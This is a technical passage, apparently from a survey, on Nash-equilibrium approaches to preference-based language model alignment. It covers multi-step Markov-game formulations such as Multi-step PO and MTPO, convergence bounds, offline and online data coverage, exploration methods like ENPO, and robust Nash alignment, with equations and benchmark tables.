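In the same experiments, ONPO failed to converge even though it makes the same update as OMWU. They differ in implementation. ONPO, SPPO and Magnetic PO treat each update as a separate optimisation problem, and Chen and colleagues allowed ten gradient steps for each. They suggest that ten weren't enough, but these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. OMWU instead took a single gradient step per update, computed from responses drawn uniformly from all the options. Uniform sampling is easy with 100 responses,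 but for text it has the same problem as EGPO. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

Tiapkin and colleagues gave the network a harder task, in which preferences vary with a context, a random matrix that stands in for the prompt. One network has to learn a different equilibrium for each context. They compared Nash Prox with Nash-MD, EGPO and online versions of IPO and DPO, averaging the results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox came closest to the regularised equilibrium, and none of the other methods improved steadily. EGPO's trial step wasn't enough to stabilise training, and online DPO diverged.

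EGPO therefore looks stable in one set of experiments and unstable in the other, probably because each neural policy in Chen and colleagues' experiments was trained on one fixed game, whereas Tiapkin and colleagues' network shared its weights across many games. A language model is closer to the second case, since training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Tiapkin and colleagues did not include OMWU in their comparison, so it remains untested in that harder setting.

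## Do the guarantees survive when an answer is written in many steps?

The theory so far covers one prompt at a time and treats a complete answer as a single move. A language model answers many prompts with the same weights and writes each answer token by token, often in a conversation where a user replies between turns. The game's value then becomes a sum over prompts and steps.

### One game per prompt

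The payoff of the preference game is an average over prompts:

$$u(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_x\big[u_x(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\,\pi'(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The KL penalty is an average over prompts too, so the regularised game in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* has the same form. Suppose a policy can choose a separate distribution for every prompt. Its strongest rival is then the one that does best on each prompt separately, so the duality gap is also an average:

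$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Gap}_x(\pi)\big]$$

Solving the game means solving a separate small game for each prompt. The rates for exact updates hold on every prompt, so they also hold on average over prompts, however many there are. The solution does not depend on how often each prompt occurs.

Shared network weights break this split, because a change that improves one answer also changes others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network must give the same answer probabilities for two equally common prompts. People prefer A to B 60% of the time on the first prompt, and B to A 90% of the time on the second. Separate policies would answer A to the first and B to the second. Averaged over both prompts, people prefer A to B only 35% of the time, so the tied network's equilibrium is to answer B to both. An unrestricted rival beats it 55% of the time by answering A to the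 first prompt and B to the second. The equilibrium now also depends on the mix of prompts. If the first prompt made up more than 80% of the data, the tied network would answer A to both.

Restricting which policies are allowed can even remove the equilibrium. Von Neumann's theorem requires that a mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, but a mixture of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any single network of the same size. In the running example, if the only allowed policies were always A, always B and always C, each would lose to one of the others, so there would be no equilibrium. Large networks are far more flexible than this, so the problem is mainly a gap in the proofs.

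### Adding up payoffs within a text

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025; a different Wu from SPPO's), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, divide a text into $H$ steps. A step can be a token, a reasoning step or a conversation turn. The state $s_h$ is all the text before step $h$, including the prompt and any user replies, and the action $a_h$ is what the model writes next.

Two players start from the same prompt and each writes its own text. At every step the preference model compares the two texts so far, and the first player receives its win probability minus one half. The value of the game is the expected total:

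$$V(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(P\big([s_h,a_h] \succ [s'_h,a'_h]\big) - \tfrac12\Big)\right]$$

A stepwise-additive value, which sums the comparisons made at each step, is still antisymmetric, so one policy can again serve both players. At equilibrium, that policy is guaranteed to win at least half of the comparisons on average over the steps, but not at least half of the comparisons between finished texts. A rival could lose the first nine of ten step comparisons and still write the text that people prefer in the end.

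Each comparison covers all the text written so far, so a better opening can count in many comparisons. Wu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards the model for getting early, simpler steps right. They also point out that feedback on the final answer alone can miss a wrong step in reasoning that happens to end correctly.

### Why the opponent's text must stay hidden

The stepwise game is a Markov game, a kind of game Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the standard version both players observe the same state, and many algorithms rely on this. For a preference game to fit that form, the state would have to be the pair of texts. A policy could then respond to its rival's draft, which a model doesn't have when it answers a user.

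The solution changes if the players can see each other's texts as they write. Suppose the running example takes two steps. In the first, a player either commits to A or continues. In the second, a player who continued chooses between B and C. The only payoff comes at the end. A player who continues and sees the opponent commit to A will choose C, which beats A 60% of the time. If both continue, both choose B, because B beats C. Continuing therefore earns 0.1 against a player who commits to A and 0 against one who continues, while committing to A earns 0 and −0.1 against the same opponents. Continuing is better in both cases, so both players continue and answer B.

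But a policy that always answers B loses to A 70% of the time if it can't see the opponent's text. A was unattractive only because the other player could switch to C in response, which requires seeing the opponent's text. Wu and colleagues therefore let each player's policy depend only on its own text.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* had already reduced the problem to a game of this kind. Each player controls its own copy of the original decision process and cannot affect the other's. Only the payoff depends on both copies. The paper calls this a factorised and independent Markov game. It proves that if each player's choices depend only on its own history, both policies in any equilibrium are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

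When preferences depend only on the final states, each player can treat the game as a single-player problem in which the opponent's policy sets the reward for each final state. These rewards change from round to round. Algorithms for adversarial Markov decision processes handle this case because they allow rewards to change arbitrarily while the environment's rules stay fixed. Each player runs one of these algorithms, and after every round the winner of the comparison receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, about $|S|^2|A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds are enough for a gap of $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

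The restriction to final states doesn't matter for text, because the final state contains the whole text. But the number of states is a problem, because $|S|^2$ is more than $10^{900}$ with 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000. The algorithm also has to learn how actions change the state, even though we already know that writing a token just adds it to the end. For preferences that depend on the whole history, the paper adapts a different algorithm, which keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data. Its guarantee depends on how complicated those models are instead of directly on the number of states.

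### Occupancy measures make the value bilinear

The algorithms for one-shot games need a payoff that is linear in each player's policy. The stepwise value isn't linear in a model's token probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, doubling the probability of each of two successive tokens makes the pair four times as likely.

The solution is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d_h^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)$, the probability that it reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, given prompt $x$. In the two-step version of the running example, the equilibrium (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has occupancies of 0.4 for committing to A and 0.6 for continuing at the first step, and 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C at the second. Dividing an action's occupancy by the probability of reaching its state recovers the original policy, so a player who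 has continued chooses B with probability 0.2/0.6, or one third.

Once the prompt is fixed, the two texts evolve independently, so the probability of any pair is a product:

$$d_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a' \mid x) = d_h^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)\; d_h^{\pi'}(s',a' \mid x)$$

Writing $u(s,a;s',a')$ for the payoff at one step, the value becomes

$$V(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{s,a,s',a'} d_h^{\pi}(s,a \mid x)\; u(s,a;s',a')\; d_h^{\pi'}(s',a' \mid x)$$

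This is linear in each player's occupancy measure. The set of possible occupancy measures is also closed under mixing, because its only constraints are linear. The probability of being in a state at step $h+1$ must equal the total probability that flows into it from step $h$. Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies, and so do the algorithms for one-shot games.

When no user replies, the occupancy at the last step is the probability of the complete answer. The stepwise game is then a one-shot game over complete answers whose payoff is a sum, so the earlier guarantees apply. The stepwise form adds an update that a model can make one step at a time. It also covers conversations, where a policy can't choose the complete text because the user writes part of it.

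### Splitting regret between the steps

Multi-step Preference Optimization (Multi-step PO), the first of two methods that Wu and colleagues propose, runs multiplicative weights separately in every state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, Q_t(s,a)\big)$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected total payoff from this step onwards if the model writes $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_t$. The opponent has followed $\pi_t$ since the prompt, so its text may be very different from $s$.

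It isn't obvious that improving each state separately improves the whole policy. The proof uses a value-difference lemma, which adapts a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford to two players. For any rival π,

$$V(\pi,\pi_t) - V(\pi_t,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi}}\left[\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_t(a \mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a)\right]$$

The left side is how much more the rival scores against $\pi_t$ than $\pi_t$ scores against itself. The right side adds up how much better the rival's choice is at each state it visits, assuming that $\pi_t$ writes the rest of the answer.

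Suppose $\pi_t$ answers A, B and C equally often, and the rival always answers C, which scores −1/30. In the first step, committing to A scores 1/30 and continuing scores −1/60, the average of B's 0 and C's −1/30. Since $\pi_t$ averages 0, the rival loses 1/60 relative to it by continuing. In the second step, $\pi_t$ averages −1/60 and C scores −1/30, so the rival loses another 1/60. The two losses add up to 1/30, the whole gap between the average scores of $\pi_t$ and the rival.

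The weights on the states depend on the rival, which stays the same in every round. Adding up the rounds therefore turns the regret of the whole policy into a weighted sum of regrets in individual states, and multiplicative weights keeps each of those small. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest probability that the starting model gives any action in any state. Since $Q_t$ is never larger than $H$, the regret in one state is at most

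$$\frac{\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\eta} + \eta\,T H^2$$

The best step size makes this $2H\sqrt{T\log(1/\pi_{\min})}$. Adding up $H$ steps multiplies it by $H$, and counting both players doubles it, so the average policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi) \leq 4H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{T}}, \qquad\text{and a gap of } \epsilon \text{ takes}\quad T = \frac{16H^4\log(1/\pi_{\min})}{\epsilon^2}$$

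The second method is an optimistic version that updates the occupancy measure itself. As in ONPO, it uses twice the current payoffs minus the previous ones:

$$d_{t+1} = \arg\max_d\; \eta\,\big\langle d,\; 2u_t - u_{t-1}\big\rangle - D(d, d_t)$$

where $u_t(s,a)$ is the expected payoff at that step against the text that $\pi_t$ writes, and $D$ measures the distance between occupancy measures. The theorem requires $D(p,q) \geq \|p-q\|_1^2/(2\lambda)$ for some constant λ, and a step size of at most $1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$. The average then reaches a gap of ε within

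$$T = \frac{10H\log(1/d_{\min})}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

updates, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy under the starting model. For the two distances that Wu and colleagues work out in detail, λ is 1, so η can be as large as 0.71. They show that both updates amount to multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of a Q-value, so nobody has to store occupancy measures for every possible text.

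### What the bounds amount to for text

The total payoff grows with the number of steps, so for 100-token answers an average gap of 0.01 per step corresponds to ε = 1. If the starting model chooses uniformly from 50,000 tokens, $\log(1/\pi_{\min})$ is 10.8 and the bound for Multi-step PO is about 17 billion updates. The bound for multiplicative weights on complete answers is 22 million for the same accuracy. In general, updating each token separately makes the bound $8H$ times larger, where $H$ is the number of steps. Much of this factor probably comes from the proof, which allows for every step losing as much as the whole answer is worth.

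The optimistic bound grows with the square of the answer's length, because it is proportional to both the length and $\log(1/d_{\min})$, which also grows linearly with length. The model reaches any particular 100-token answer with probability $50{,}000^{-100}$, so the logarithm is 1,082 and the bound is about 1.5 million updates, compared with about 430,000 for the one-shot optimistic method. A real model gives many tokens far less than a 1 in 50,000 chance, which makes both stepwise bounds larger.

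Both guarantees apply to an average of the policies' occupancy measures rather than their token probabilities. Suppose one policy always answers "Yes, certainly" and another always answers "No, sorry". After the word "Yes", their average should follow only the first policy, because the second never produces that word. An easy way to get this average is to pick one of the saved models at random at the start of each conversation and use it until the end. As with one-shot games, this requires keeping every model. The practical versions of both methods return the last policy instead, which neither theorem covers.

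### Shortcuts in the practical versions

Computing the exact score $Q_t$ requires finishing the text many times and comparing the results with texts the opponent has written from the prompt onwards. The practical algorithm instead samples several continuations from the same state and compares them with one another. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that both players' states come from the same distribution. But two independent draws from that distribution are usually different texts, so comparing continuations of a single state measures something different from $Q_t$.

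The main conversation experiments compare only the next response, ignoring later turns. With this one-step estimate, Multi-step PO is essentially SPPO applied at each turn, so training doesn't reward the model for planning ahead. Using the rest of the conversation in the estimate helped slightly in the first two iterations, but by the third, the two estimates gave similar win rates against the base model.

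As in SPPO, a fixed number replaces the normalising constant. Wu and colleagues choose this number so that a response keeps its current probability if it ties in all its remaining comparisons. In the optimistic version, the number is a tunable parameter.

### Experiments with feedback at each step

Wu and colleagues ran the only test close to the theory on ten random gridworlds, small artificial environments with up to 100 states and 10 actions, where they could compute the Q-values exactly. The optimistic version came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while Multi-step PO needed 2,000. This fits the predicted difference between 1/ε and 1/ε², but language model runs stop long before 100 updates.

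For conversations, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations and tested it on MT-Bench-101, a set of multi-turn tasks such as remembering earlier details and rephrasing an answer. PairRM, a small preference model, supplied the training comparisons. GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 to 10, and the base model scored 6.22. In the table, Step-DPO is a version of DPO that compares continuations from a shared beginning.

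| Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Step-DPO | 6.43 | 6.55 | 6.44 |
| Multi-step PO | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| Optimistic version | same as Multi-step PO | 6.74 | 6.78 |

SPPO compared whole conversations here, so its lower scores suggest that comparing each turn helped. The extra 0.04 from optimism is too small to count as evidence of faster convergence, especially since the scores have no error bars and come from a single judge. With the optimistic version, the score for changing the format of an answer rose from 6.48 to 7.64, but the score for mathematical reasoning fell from 4.46 to 4.31.

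The mathematics experiments used Qwen2-7B-Instruct with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder benchmark. The original Step-DPO relied on GPT-4 to find the first wrong step in a solution, whereas the other methods needed only a preference model to compare solutions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Original Step-DPO, with GPT-4 | 86.8% | 58.4% |
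| Step-DPO with a preference model | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| Multi-step PO | 87.3% | 57.9% |
| Optimistic version | 87.8% | 57.9% |

Matching Step-DPO without GPT-4's error detection is useful, but the differences are small. The optimistic version solved six more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems than Multi-step PO. These runs also used only the preference between finished solutions, so they don't test feedback summed over reasoning steps. When Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback directly, Multi-step PO scored the same on GSM8K with both and 0.14 percentage points higher on MATH with the final preference alone.

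### One preference at the end

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue against judging individual turns. A chatbot that asks for more information may look worse than one that answers immediately, even if the user's reply then leads to a better answer. A seller's high opening price may seem like a mistake but lead to a better deal. Their game instead uses a single preference between the two finished conversations.

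In this case, there are no preferences at individual steps to add up, but the theory still works because the payoff is linear in the probability that each player reaches each final conversation. The payoff can also be treated as a sum over steps in which every term but the last is zero, as in the two-step version of the running example. The proofs do need the two texts to evolve independently.

The KL penalty does split into steps. The user's replies have the same probabilities whichever model they follow, so they cancel in the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a conversation. This leaves

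$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)$$

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), their algorithm, applies the INPO update in every state, with a Q-value in place of the win rate. This Q-value is the probability of eventually winning against a conversation that the current policy writes from the beginning, minus τ times the remaining KL charges. A value-difference lemma again combines the improvements in separate states. With $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, Shani and colleagues prove that the last iterate approaches the unique equilibrium of the regularised game:

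$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) \leq \frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\tau^2(t+1)}, \qquad Q_{\max} \leq \max\{4\tau H\log(1/\mu_{\min}),\,1\}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference model gives any action.

This bound has the same 1/T form as Nash-MD's guarantee, but it also depends on the length of the conversation and on the probability of the reference model's least likely response. For ten turns of 50 tokens each and a uniform reference model, $\log(1/\mu_{\min})$ is about 541. The first term in the maximum is then larger for any τ above about 0.00005, so τ cancels and the bound becomes roughly 150 billion divided by the number of updates. The theorem shows that the last policy converges, but it gives no useful estimate of how quickly.

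The version Shani and colleagues ran uses ordinary policy gradients with a learned estimate of each turn's value. They dropped the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, reasoning that the penalty for moving away from the reference model already keeps training stable, though they expect that restoring the first penalty would help. They also tested a variant whose opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, as in Nash-MD.

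In the main experiment, Education Dialogue, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student who prefers to learn in a particular way. Gemini Ultra generated the conversations and the preferences, and the trained models were T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. With a smaller model as the judge, MTPO's conversations beat those of the initial fine-tuned model 91% of the time, those of single-turn RLHF 61% and those of multi-turn RLHF 57%. The mixture variant beat MTPO 56% of the time. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter mixture variant beat multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time.

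One of the single-turn baselines compared two alternative turns only after finishing both conversations, so it accounted for later turns. MTPO still beat the RLHF version of that baseline 60% of the time and the Nash-MD version 70% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such comparisons go out of date as the policy changes, and that they only cover conversations that began the same way. Multi-step PO's practical estimate has the second limitation, but the method collects new comparisons in each iteration.

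The results were reversed on MT-Bench-101, where Multi-step PO scored 6.63 after one iteration with feedback on each turn and 6.46 with feedback on the finished conversation. The tasks probably explain the difference. MT-Bench-101 supplies the user's questions in advance, so an answer can't change what the user asks next, and Wu and colleagues note that later answers add noise when the questions are unrelated. In Education Dialogue, the student reacts to the teacher, so an early choice affects the rest of the conversation.

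### When the user's replies are random

Shani and colleagues also tested MTPO on Car Dealer, in which a dealer negotiates with a simulated customer and the reward is the sale price. Preferences between conversations followed a Bradley-Terry model based on the price, so they contained no cycles. When training used the true rewards or preferences, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 58.4 and MTPO 57.1. With models learned from preference data, RLHF reached 53.2 and MTPO 58.6. These are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.3.

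MTPO's lead over RLHF here can't come from handling cyclic preferences. Shani and colleagues suggest that the learned preference model may generalise better than the learned reward model. The same could be true in Education Dialogue, so the win rates there don't show how much of the improvement comes from solving a game.

When the user's replies are random, the equilibrium can also differ from the policy with the highest average reward, even if Bradley-Terry holds and policies are unconstrained. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* states that the two coincide when actions have deterministic results, as they do when a model writes a single answer. In a conversation, the outcome also depends on the user's replies, so the model can't choose it. Suppose one sales strategy always earns a reward of 50, while another earns 60 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. If these are the only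 two options, the second is the equilibrium because it wins 60% of comparisons, although its average reward is only 36.

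## What is left of the guarantees with sampled preferences and limited data?

Most of the convergence theorems so far assume exact win rates. Developers have only a finite number of comparisons, which leaves three sources of error. Judgements are noisy, so the estimated win rates are slightly wrong. Some answers never appear in the data, so their estimates could be completely wrong. The network may also be unable to represent the policy computed from these estimates.

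The statistical results below bound the combined error from noise and missing data, but most leave out error from the network's limits. They assume that the list of candidate preference models contains the true one, and that the policy can be any distribution over the reference model's possible answers. Tiapkin and colleagues' analysis of network weights does include a term for what the network can't represent.

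### Why a game needs data on bad answers

Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, and the data compare A, B and C many times but never include D. If D always loses, the equilibrium is still (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) over A, B and C. If D always wins, the equilibrium is to answer D every time. The data look the same in both cases. A policy that answers D with probability $p$ has a gap of at least $p$ in the first case and $1-p$ in the second, so no choice of $p$ keeps the gap below 0.5 in both.

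The data must therefore include comparisons between the equilibrium and every other response, not only comparisons among the equilibrium's own responses. They needn't compare bad responses with each other, because if D and E both lose to the equilibrium, it doesn't matter which is better. This condition is called unilateral coverage, because only one player at a time departs from equilibrium. Cui and Du proved in 2022 that learning a zero-sum game from a fixed dataset requires it in general. For a single agent maximising a reward, by contrast, data that cover the best policy are enough.

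In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) measure coverage with a coefficient $C$. When two candidate preference models nearly agree on the data, $C$ limits how much larger their average squared disagreement can become if one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other uses any policy. $C$ can be small even when many pairs are missing from the data if the candidates generalise well, but a single missing pair can make it infinite if they have a separate number for every pair.

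### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ye and colleagues gave the earlier offline guarantee for the regularised game in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. Their pessimistic method fits a preference model, keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the data are close to the fitted model's, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across the remaining models and possible rival policies. If only some of the remaining models predict that an untested answer will win, the method does not count those wins in its favour.

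With $M$ candidate models and $n$ comparisons, their theorem implies that, with 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \leq 8\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(100M)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a similar coverage coefficient. The formula doesn't contain τ.

Zhang and colleagues drop the pessimism. They fit the preference model by least squares and solve the regularised game as if the fitted model were correct. Their bound falls faster with $n$ but depends on τ:

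$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \leq \text{constant} \times \left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{\tau^3}\right)\frac{C\log(100M)}{n}$$

The proof is short when both players share one policy. Let $\hat P$ be the fitted model and $\hat\pi$ its regularised equilibrium. Let $e(y)$ be the error in a response's win rate against the true equilibrium, $\hat P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau) - P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)$. The strong monotonicity identity that explained why the penalty stops the cycling then gives

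$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*_\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\hat\pi)\big] = \sum_y \big(\hat\pi(y)-\pi^*_\tau(y)\big)\,e(y)$$

Antisymmetry has removed all errors except those against the true equilibrium, which is why unilateral coverage is enough without pessimism. Let $E$ be the largest error $|e(y)|$. The right side is at most $E$ times the total change in probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least τ times the square of that change. Therefore

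$$\sum_y |\hat\pi(y)-\pi^*_\tau(y)| \leq \frac{E}{\tau}$$

The best reply to a policy is a smooth function of that policy, and small departures from a best reply lose only a second-order amount. The gap therefore grows with the square of the change in probabilities, and for win-rate payoffs it is at most $(2/\tau + 1/(4\tau^3))E^2$. With least squares, the average squared error falls as $1/n$, so the gap falls at this faster rate.

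For example, a win rate estimated from 10,000 judgements of an evenly matched pair has a standard error of 0.005. If $E$ is 0.005 and τ is 0.1, the probabilities change by at most 0.05 in total and the gap is at most 0.007. If τ is 0.01 instead, the bound on the gap is above 6, which is too large to guarantee anything.

If we ignore constants and coverage, the new bound is tighter than the pessimistic one only when $n$ exceeds $1/\tau^6$. That threshold is a million comparisons for τ = 0.1, a trillion for τ = 0.01, and about $10^{19}$ for the τ of about 0.00067 in the main *COMAL* runs.

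The $1/n$ rate also holds only for the regularised game. Approaching the original equilibrium requires shrinking τ as the data grow, which increases the statistical error. Balancing this error against the penalty's bias gives a guaranteed gap that shrinks at a rate of order $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the pessimistic method's $n^{-1/2}$. Solving the fitted game approximately, with $T$ rounds of self-play, adds an error of order $1/(\tau\sqrt{T})$.

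Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (a different Chen from OMWU's), aim to extend the $1/n$ rate to games with $H$ steps. They estimate Q-values from the last step backwards and solve a small regularised game in each state. But the condition in their theorem rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{\tau} + \log\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}} \leq \frac{1}{4H^2}$$

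with $\mu_{\min}$ defined as in MTPO's bound. If the reference policy ever has two possible actions, $\mu_{\min}$ is at most one half, so the left side is at least 0.69. The right side is never above 0.25. As printed, the theorem therefore applies only when there is nothing to learn.

### How good is the coverage for language models?

Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can cover the answers a language model needs. They cite an RLHF run by Bai and colleagues in which the trained model assigned its answers, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the probability that the initial model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it.

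These figures compare the probabilities of whole texts, whereas $C$ depends on how preference predictions generalise. A preference model may score an answer correctly even if the reference model would almost never generate it. The evidence makes poor coverage plausible but doesn't measure $C$.

The size of the model class is a problem even with perfect coverage. If every setting of 0.4 billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate candidate, $\log M$ is about 4.4 billion, so both bounds would require billions of comparisons. A finer measure of complexity would probably give a much smaller number, but nobody has calculated that number for these models.

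### Choosing what to compare during training

Online methods can collect comparisons where the data are thin. In Ye and colleagues' version, the main policy is the equilibrium of the current fitted model. A second policy, the enhancer, generates answers whose results against the main policy are most uncertain given the data. A new batch of comparisons between the two policies then improves the fit.

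The number of batches depends on the eluder coefficient $d$, which limits how often a model that fits all the earlier comparisons can predict new ones badly. Reaching a gap of ε takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms, and again the bound doesn't contain τ. The bound guarantees that one of the main policies is good, but finding out which one requires a validation set.

Finding the most uncertain policy isn't practical for a language model, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues drew four answers from the main policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the enhancer's answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for three iterations. It beat a model trained offline with IPO in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the same preference model that supplied the feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, its win rate was 17.7%,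 compared with 9.4% for the offline model. But the online model also received fresh data in each iteration, so the results support collecting data online but don't test exploration by uncertainty.

Simple self-play has no enhancer and compares only responses that the current policy already tends to give, so it can fail badly when τ is small. Suppose there are two responses, and the better one, R, always beats the other but has probability $e^{-1/(4\tau)}$ under the reference model. At the regularised equilibrium, R's win rate is higher than the other response's by exactly 1/2, so the exponential in the fixed-point equation multiplies R's odds by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$, which raises them to about $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ to one. The equilibrium policy therefore almost always gives R, but a model that starts from the reference needs about $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples to produce R once.

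*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves this kind of lower bound for INPO. For some preferences, the gap of INPO with a fixed batch size stays above some constant until it has used about $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples. This is about 12 samples for τ = 0.1 and 72 billion for τ = 0.01.

The example also shows that a bound can depend on τ even when τ doesn't appear in it. If the offline data come from the reference model and the candidate preference models can't generalise to R, the coverage coefficient is also at least of order $e^{1/(4\tau)}$.

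Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which the same paper proposes, removes the exponential by changing INPO in two ways. First, it adds a loss term that rewards the new policy for keeping probability on the previous policy's samples, which prevents the update from moving too far. Second, it computes an explorer policy, whose answers reveal the largest disagreement between the current policy and some alternative, relative to their disagreement on the data so far. The next round includes comparisons on those answers.

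ENPO's regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and depends polynomially on $1/\tau$. It doesn't need a separate preference model or an exact equilibrium solver. However, the theorem assumes that the policy class contains nearly every update, and round $t$ uses on the order of $t^3$ comparisons, so a hundred rounds would take about 25 million.

A variant called Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) again uses the preference model and the exact solver, and searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt. Its gaps over $T$ rounds sum to at most order $d\log(TM)/\tau$. The ENPO paper credits Nayak and colleagues with an earlier logarithmic bound for KL-regularised zero-sum Markov games. That bound also avoids the exponential, but only with linear function approximation, which represents the unknown quantities as weighted sums of known features.

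The following table ignores logarithms and constants. For ENPO it shows only the leading term, with its coverage coefficient held fixed.

| Method | Data | Proved gap | As τ goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, offline | $n$ fixed comparisons | $\sqrt{C/n}$ | Unchanged unless $C$ grows |
| Zhang and colleagues | $n$ fixed comparisons | $(1/\tau+1/\tau^3)\,C/n$ | Grows as $1/\tau^3$ |
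| Ye and colleagues, online | $n$ chosen comparisons | $d/\sqrt{n}$ | Unchanged |
| ENPO | $T$ rounds | $1/(\tau^2\sqrt{T})$ on average | Grows as $1/\tau^2$ |
| BENPO | $T$ rounds | $d/(\tau T)$ on average | Grows as $1/\tau$ |

### Does exploration help in practice?

The language model version, Direct ENPO (DENPO), replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute. The paper compares DENPO with INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts in each of three iterations. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4o mini, averaged over three training runs. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

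| η | τ | AlpacaEval 2, INPO | AlpacaEval 2, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

Before this training, the model scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard. DENPO and INPO perform about equally with the smallest step size. DENPO's advantage comes from larger steps, with which INPO performs very badly. The likelihood term could explain this advantage by stabilising training, even if exploration contributed nothing, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. The feedback also came from a scalar reward model, so the training preferences contained no cycles.

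The exponential lower bound describes a worst case. For τ = 0.0025 it is about $10^{43}$ samples, yet INPO substantially improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 60,000 prompts. Before training, the model presumably already gave good answers often enough for self-play to find them.

### Guarding against a wrong preference model

More data can't fix a preference model that describes the wrong people, or people whose preferences later change. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, look for a policy that does well under every preference model near the estimated one. They measure the distance by adding up the KL divergences between the two models' win probabilities over all pairs of responses, and allow a total of at most ρ. The policy then faces an adversary who chooses both the rival and the preference model:

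$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{P \text{ within } \rho}\; u_\tau(\pi,\pi';P)$$

In the running example, a ρ of about 0.02 is enough to turn C's 60% win rate over A into a tie. Always answering A would then beat the original equilibrium 54% of the time. With 100 judgements for each of the three pairs, a 95% confidence region corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04, so the data couldn't rule out that tie.

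The adversary breaks the symmetry that lets one policy serve both players. Its choices of rival policy and preference model also interact, and the resulting minimisation belongs to a class of problems that is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues solve a substitute game that replaces the fixed limit on the adversary's divergence with a penalty of γ per unit, where another player adjusts γ. They update the main policy, the rival policy, the preference model and γ together by optimistic mirror descent.

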